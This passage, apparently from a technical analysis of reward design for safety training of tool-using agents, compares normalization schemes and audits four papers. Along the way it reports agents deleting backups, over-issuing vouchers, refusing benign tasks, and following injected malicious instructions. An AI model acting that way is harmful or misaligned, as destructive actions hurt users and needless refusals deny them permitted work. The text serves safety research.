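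One benefit of penalizing violations so lightly is that gating never makes an attempt worth less than doing nothing. Suppose an agent's attempts succeed cleanly 30% of the time and delete backups without succeeding 20% of the time. The average gated score is 0.3. Subtracting a penalty with λ = 2 instead gives an average of 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.1, which is worse than the 0 an idle agent scores. Gating can still stall training if violations are so common that few groups contain a clean success, which is how Girgis and colleagues explain the poor results of their gated driving model.

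The two can be combined by withholding the task reward after a violation and also subtracting λ:

S = R(1 − C) − λC

Every violation then scores −λ, which is lower than a harmless failure however small λ is. With mean-only advantages and λ = 0.5, the violating rollout in group C gets an advantage of −0.44, and a violation in a failed rollout also lowers the reward by 0.5. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would again turn the −0.44 into −2.65.

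### Why changing the weight may do nothing

In their mathematics experiments, Liu and colleagues found that reward weights had surprisingly little effect, and then tested a method related to gating. They first trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a fixed weight of 1 on correctness and four weights on staying within 4,000 tokens. They then repeated the training with a conditioned length reward, which the model earned only if its answer was also correct. Each cell shows accuracy on AIME 2024, followed by the share of overlong answers.

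| Length weight | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

With the plain reward, halving the length reward's weight from 1.0 to 0.5 changed the share of answers that were too long by 0.2 percentage points for GRPO and 0.6 for GDPO. Before training, that share was 85.6%. Liu and colleagues argue that the length reward is so much easier to earn than the correctness reward that the model maximizes it at almost any weight.

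The exchange rate may explain this insensitivity to the weight. If shortening an answer usually loses the model less than half the reward for a correct answer, then weights of 0.5 and 1.0 both make it worthwhile, and the model behaves much the same under either. Its behavior changes only when the weight falls below the reward lost by shortening. The same could happen with a safety penalty if the agent can leave the backups alone with little loss of task success. A developer may then see no difference between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 and wrongly conclude that the weight isn't working. Under GRPO, the length weight also cancels out in any group where only length varies. GDPO avoids this within-group cancellation and was still insensitive, so the cancellation can't be the whole explanation.

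Conditioning the length reward raised accuracy at every weight for both methods, but many more answers exceeded the limit. At a weight of 1.0, the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2% for GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% for GDPO. Wrong answers no longer lost reward for being too long, just as failed rollouts lose none for deleting backups under gating. The increase was largest where the model fails most often. On the easier MATH benchmark, only 2.7% of the GRPO model's answers were too long. Difficult problems also need longer solutions, so the missing length penalty on wrong answers is probably only part of the reason.

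Liu and colleagues write that weights had a more predictable effect once the length reward was conditioned. This is clear for GRPO on AIME, where the share of overlong answers rose steadily as the weight fell. But GDPO's share jumped from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first reduction in weight and then barely changed.

The sweep also allows a fairer comparison of GRPO and GDPO than a single weight does. With the plain reward, GDPO at a weight of 0.75 had higher AIME accuracy and fewer overlong answers than GRPO at any of the four weights. With the conditioned reward, GDPO at 1.0 did the same. A stricter effective penalty can't explain this, because no GRPO setting matched GDPO on both measures. GDPO's average lead across all five benchmarks is smaller. With the conditioned reward, the best average accuracy was 71.2% for GDPO, with 13.8% of answers too long, and 70.6% for GRPO, with 20.2% too long.

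In safety training, it matters which reward depends on the other. Liu and colleagues made the easy reward depend on the hard one. Following a safety rule is often easier than completing the task, since an agent that does nothing follows it perfectly. Their method would therefore give a safety bonus only after a success. In group C, the destructive success would earn the task reward without the bonus, the harmless failures would earn nothing, and GRPO would give the violator an advantage of +2.65. A developer who puts safety first has to make the task reward depend on safety instead, which the length experiments don't test.

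### The schemes side by side

The table shows the violating rollout's advantage at λ = 0.5 in groups B and C. The rows for GDPO and the batch-wide divisor assume that the batch contains only groups A, B and C.

| Scheme | What λ means | Every rollout succeeds, one violates (B) | Only an unsafe rollout succeeds (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint normalization | Successes offset by one violation, but only within a group | −2.65 at any λ | +2.65 at any λ below 1, −2.65 above 1 |
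| Separate normalization | Weight per standard deviation | −1.32, proportional to λ | +1.32, falling to 0 at λ = 1 |
| GDPO | Weight per standard deviation, with a scale set by the batch | −1.96 | +1.96 |
| MO-GRPO | Nothing, since rescaling the cost has no effect | −1.87 | 0 |
| Mean-only | Successes offset by one violation, in every group | −0.44, proportional to λ | +0.44, falling to 0 at λ = 1 |
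| Mean-only with a batch-wide divisor | The same, with a scale set by the batch | −1.46 | +1.46 |
| Gating with GRPO | No λ; a violation cancels a success and costs nothing in a failure | −2.65 | No update |
| Gating with mean-only advantages | The same | −0.88 | No update |
| Learned multiplier | Whatever weight meets the limit, in the units of the normalization used | Depends on the normalization | Depends on the normalization |

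## How are penalties scaled in safety training for tool-using agents?

GDPO's tool-calling experiments rewarded format and correctness, so they aren't evidence about safety penalties. Four other papers are more relevant. *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a clinical agent that questions a simulated patient, orders tests, and then either treats the patient or refers them to a specialist. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that can check a plan for risks before calling a tool and can refuse the task. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about images using "virtual tools", named reasoning steps that the model writes out as text. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a customer-service agent that can hand out vouchers.

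All four work with models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their penalties have little else in common:

| Study | What lowers the score | How the score becomes an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Treating a patient who needs a specialist, or the reverse; expensive tests | Separate normalization with learned multipliers |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Losing a comparison with another rollout in the group | Joint normalization of a sum of three terms |
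| Xu and colleagues | A safety score below 0.6 | Mean-only, after a safety gate |
| Gao and colleagues | Issuing a voucher | Joint normalization over turns, with a learned multiplier |

### A limit of zero

Chen and colleagues use Constrained GRPO to train a clinical agent that earns 5 points for a correct diagnosis and up to 3 for its treatment plan. Its safety cost is 1 if it makes the wrong choice between treating and referring, and 0 otherwise, with a limit of zero. A second cost is the price of the tests it orders, with a limit of $100 per consultation.

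With a limit of zero, the safety multiplier can never fall, because the measured violation rate can't be below zero. Chen and colleagues cap the multiplier at 6 to keep training stable. Once it reaches the cap, it stays there as a fixed weight of 6 per standard deviation. Their formula also omits Girgis and colleagues' rule that the weights add up to 1. In a group of eight, a lone wrong decision would therefore lower its rollout's advantage by 6 × 2.65 = 15.9, while the task reward could contribute at most 2.65.

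The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, where the GRPO column is a run on a single combined reward.

| | Before training | GRPO | Constrained GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 40.4% | 48.5% | 52.2% |
| Treatment score | 18.4% | 20.0% | 20.5% |
| Correct choice between treating and referring | 47.4% | 48.7% | 51.0% |
| Missed referrals | 89.6% | 83.6% | 82.1% |
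| Unnecessary referrals | 21.1% | 28.5% | 26.1% |
| Cost of tests | $445 | $438 | $435 |

Constrained GRPO did better than GRPO on every measure, but the safety gains are very small. It missed three fewer referrals among the 201 test patients who needed one, and made about seven fewer unnecessary referrals among 284 patients. Chen and colleagues tuned the reward weights and the cap for each method, which makes the comparison fairer than if both had used the same weight. However, the two runs differ in both the normalization and the way they set the penalty, so the gains can't be attributed to either one alone.

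The agent broke both limits on the test patients. It still made the wrong choice in 49% of cases and spent more than four times the permitted amount on tests. Chen and colleagues call the remaining safety gap an open problem.

Part of the explanation may be that the agent rarely sampled a referral. Before training, it missed 89.6% of the referrals it should have made. At that rate, at least 0.896⁸ = 42% of groups of eight samples for patients who need a referral contain none, and the share is higher if the agent misses some kinds of patient more often than others. In those groups, every sample gets the same safety penalty, so the penalty cancels out at any multiplier.

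The safety cost itself is another likely cause. Chen and colleagues call missed referrals high-stakes and asymmetric, but their safety cost weights missed and unnecessary referrals equally. Since 284 of the 485 test patients can stay with the general practitioner, an agent that referred no one would miss every necessary referral but still choose correctly 58.6% of the time, more often than any of the three versions in the table. Among the untrained models in the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest share of correct choices, 60.2%, and missed 77.1% of referrals. A higher multiplier increases the penalty for both errors together, so a developer who thinks a missed referral is ten times as bad as an unnecessary one has to build that weighting into the safety cost or give each error its own limit.

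### A limit of 30%

Gao and colleagues penalize an agent for issuing vouchers in simulated disputes over food deliveries, although it may issue them in up to 30% of conversations. Each turn's score is the customer's final satisfaction, plus a grade for how well the turn followed the service rules, minus λ if the agent issued a voucher in that turn. Training then normalizes these scores with the mean and standard deviation of all the turns.

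Scoring individual turns puts the penalty on the turn with the voucher and spares the harmless turns before it. It can also make the penalty larger. Suppose four conversations have six turns each, only one of the 24 turns contains a voucher, and the scores are otherwise equal. Normalizing over all 24 turns gives that turn an advantage of −√23 ≈ −4.80 at any λ. If whole rollouts were scored instead, the only violator in the group of four would get −√3 ≈ −1.73.

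A PID controller, a feedback rule from engineering, sets the multiplier based on the current distance from the limit, the accumulated distance over past steps, and the latest change. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the agent issued vouchers in 38.8% of conversations without a penalty, 34.5% with a simpler update of the multiplier, and 30.8% with the PID controller. A fixed weight lowered the rate to 24.6% and customer satisfaction to 2.52 out of 5, compared with 2.74 under the controller. The fixed weight was therefore too high for a 30% limit, and a smaller one might also have brought the rate close to 30%.

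The penalty also accounts for only a small part of the total reduction. The untrained model issued vouchers in 77.5% of conversations with difficult customers. Training on the grades for following service rules, without satisfaction or the penalty in the score, reduced this to 41.2%.

Cost control didn't reduce task success in other tool-using work. On a public benchmark of customer service with tools, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 47.4% of retail tasks, 28.0% of airline tasks and 24.6% of telecom tasks, compared with 43.9%, 20.0% and 20.2% for a version trained only to imitate good conversations. These tests didn't measure vouchers or any other cost.

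### Ranking rollouts instead of penalizing them

Agarwal and colleagues score rollouts by pairwise comparison instead of using a penalty weight for violations. They sample four rollouts for each task and have a language model compare every pair. A rollout gets 1 point for each win and 0.5 for each tie, so its total is between 0 and 3. They add up to 2 points for correct formatting and subtract (L − 400)/400 points for each turn of L tokens that is longer than 400 tokens. GRPO then normalizes the sum.

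The judge's prompt sets the trade-off between safety and task reward through three instructions: prefer immediate refusal of harmful tasks, prefer completion of benign ones, and favor helpful completion in borderline cases. The prompt gives no numerical rate, such as one violation offsetting two successes, and the judge may apply a different rate to each task.

Ranking helps when a 0/1 cost fails to distinguish between rollouts. If all four rollouts of the disk-space agent delete backups, their 0/1 costs are equal and cancel, but a judge can still rank them by how much they deleted or how early they stopped. With no ties, the four scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training moves toward less destructive behavior, but it also reinforces the least destructive rollout at nearly full strength, even though it deleted backups too.

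In an ablation with Qwen2.5-7B, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the comparisons between rollouts with a separate verdict on each one, "appropriate" or "inappropriate". With separate verdicts, the model had a harm score of 0.14 on AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious requests to agents, and refused 79% of harmful tasks. With comparisons, the harm score was 0.09 and the refusal rate was 87%. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gain to the judge's ability to tell an early refusal from a late one. Comparisons may also help by spreading out the scores, because when all four separate verdicts agree, the safety term drops out and only formatting and length determine the update.

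The complete method affected the three models very differently:

| Model | Harm score | Refuses harmful tasks | Refuses benign tasks | Completes benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 78% → 91% |

The last column comes from a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench. Phi-4 became more useful but less safe, and it followed malicious instructions planted in the user's prompt in 28% of cases, up from 19%. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this pattern as the method correcting each model's main weakness. A developer with a strict safety requirement might not accept this change in Phi-4, and the method has no λ that the developer could raise.

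For Qwen3, the length penalty may have mattered more than the safety judgments. Before training, the model wrote an average of 1,172 tokens per turn on benign AgentHarm tasks. The penalty for a turn of that length is 1.93 points, nearly as much as for two lost comparisons. After training, the average was 262 tokens, the harm score had hardly changed, and the model used its explicit safety check in only 0.1% of turns.

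### Auditing a published reward

Xu and colleagues publish enough of their weights to work out what a violation costs. Their total reward is

R = 0.1 × format + 0.2 × depth + 0.7 × semantic score

Format is 0 or 1. Depth rewards a longer chain of virtual tools without repetition and reaches 1 at six calls. For the semantic score, a judge model rates task success, safety, helpfulness and tool quality on scales that run from 0 to 1 after conversion. The gate then works as follows:

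- If safety is below 0.6, the semantic score is 0.2 times the safety rating, and nothing else counts.
- If safety and task success are both at least 0.6, it is a weighted average, with weights of 0.40 for task success, 0.20 for safety, 0.25 for helpfulness and 0.15 for tool quality.
- If the response is safe but the task fails, the weights are 0.50, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.05, and the result can't exceed 0.6.

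The following calculation uses these weights and is not a finding of Xu and colleagues. It assumes that every rollout has the right format and six different tool calls, which together earn 0.3. Good ratings are 0.9 and bad ones 0.3.

| Outcome | Task | Safety | Helpfulness | Tool quality | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.930 |
| Safe refusal | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.615 |
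| Unsafe success | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.342 |

A violation lowers a successful rollout's reward by 0.588 points, while failing the task without a violation lowers it by 0.315, so one violation offsets 1.87 successes. The reward contains no explicit λ, but for successful rollouts it behaves like a penalty with λ = 1.87.

Xu and colleagues train with groups of four rollouts. In each group below, one rollout succeeds unsafely. "Change" is how much that rollout's advantage differs from what it would be if the rollout had succeeded safely.

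| Group | Mean-only advantage | Change | Advantage under GRPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: the other three succeed safely | −0.44 | −0.44 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| Medium: one safe success, two refusals | −0.28 | −0.44 | −1.36 | −2.36 |
| Hard: three refusals | −0.20 | −0.44 | −1.73 | −3.46 |

With the mean-only advantages that Xu and colleagues use, a violation lowers a rollout's advantage by 0.44 at every level of difficulty. Dividing by the standard deviation would make this reduction twice as large in the hard group as in the easy one. In the earlier six-level example with λ = 0.5, the penalty instead grew as tasks became easier and vanished on the hardest. The direction differs because the exchange rate here is above 1, so a violation in the hard group makes the best rollout the worst.

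The gate also makes the reward sensitive to small rating errors near the threshold. For a rollout rated 0.9 on everything else, lowering the safety rating from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the reward by only 0.04, but lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 takes off another 0.52. Severity hardly matters below the threshold, where a drop from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the reward by 0.06.

The trained models did well on both safety and helpfulness. GPT-5-mini graded their answers on five safety benchmarks. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of answers with the highest safety grade rose from 53.2% before any training to 77.0% after two stages of training on examples and preferences, and to 86.3% after reinforcement learning. The corresponding figures for helpfulness were 52.9%, 73.2% and 80.8%.

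In an ablation with the 3-billion-parameter model, a simpler version of the reward raised the top safety share from 70.8% to 82.3%. The full reward, which adds the depth reward and the tool-quality rating, raised it to 84.4%. The ablation didn't test removing the gate or dividing by the standard deviation, so it doesn't show how much either choice contributed. The virtual tools also can't damage anything, so learning to write a safe answer after a chain of labeled reasoning steps doesn't show that a model would leave a backup folder alone when using real tools.

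### Refusal as a safe failure

A refusal is a harmless failure, so it ranks above a destructive success only when the exchange rate is above 1. Any normalization that shifts the exchange rate therefore changes the incentive to refuse.

In the hard group of the audit, each of the three refusals gets a mean-only advantage of +0.07 and would get +0.58 under GRPO. A positive advantage is sensible if the request is harmful. If the request is benign but difficult, training reinforces refusal because the only other rollout in the group scored lower. Once all four rollouts refuse in the same way, the agent gets no training signal to attempt the task.

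The rest of the reward can override the gate, so a blunt refusal can score lower than an elaborate harmful answer. The semantic score alone ranks every response with a safety rating of 0.6 or more above every response below that threshold. But a refusal after only two tool calls earns nothing for depth. If it is rated 0.1 for task success and helpfulness, 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for tool quality, its total is 0.296, less than the 0.342 for the unsafe success with six tool calls.

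How the rating is converted also affects unnecessary refusals, which the judge's instructions rate 6 or 7 out of 10 for safety. Dividing by ten puts both ratings at or above the threshold of 0.6. Mapping 1 to 0 and 10 to 1 would instead turn the 6 into 0.56, and the gate would treat a refusal with that rating as a violation.

Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which a refusal scores well on a harmless request. A user asks for a summary of research on sound therapy. One rollout finds and reads a research file and scores 2.5 in the comparisons. A second refuses because the subject needs professional expertise and scores 2.0. The other two answer from memory and score 1.0 and 0.5. If only these scores count toward the reward, GRPO gives the refusal an advantage of +0.63, even though the judge is instructed that an agent shouldn't refuse benign tasks. Agarwal and colleagues explain that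 the judge ranks a refusal above an unverified answer.

The other two reward terms probably favor refusal as well. A refusal takes a single short turn, which is easy to format and unlikely to incur a length penalty. In the sound-therapy group, the rollout that read the file would lose 0.5 points for one 600-token turn and no longer score higher than the refusal. This may help explain why Qwen3, the most verbose of the three models, refused more benign tasks after training.

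A referral is the clinical agent's equivalent of a refusal. Once the agent makes a diagnosis, the workflow allows only treatment, so an agent that refers a patient gives up any points for naming the disease. A correct referral earns no reward and only avoids the safety penalty. The reward and the penalty therefore both favor treating patients the agent can treat, but only the penalty favors referring patients who need a specialist.

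Safety results are hard to interpret without the refusal rate on harmless tasks. VLGuard, a safety-training method that Xu and colleagues use for comparison, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's top safety share from 53.2% to 68.7%, but its top helpfulness share fell from 52.9% to 8.4%.

### Comparisons still missing

None of these four papers compares joint and separate normalization on a safety measure with the rest of the training held fixed. Chen and colleagues come closest, and their environment would suit such a test. The test would keep the rewards, costs and multiplier rule of the Constrained GRPO run, change only the order of weighting and standardization, and repeat the comparison at several limits with several random seeds.

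The four papers also don't report violation rates by task difficulty, measured as the share of attempts that succeed. Gao and colleagues do separate customers by how cooperative they are. Their smaller model issued vouchers to 30.8% of the difficult customers and 34.6% of the easy ones, and the larger model to 27.5% and 28.7%. Each figure comes from 240 conversations, so a difference of about 4 points is within sampling error. The two groups were also close in difficulty, with satisfaction scores of 2.74 and 2.82 for the smaller model.

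Joint normalization, with a penalty worth less than one success, may let violations persist on tasks without a known safe solution and remove them from tasks that the agent always solves. Breaking down violations by task success rate would show whether this happens. An overall violation rate averages the two effects and could be the same under either method.
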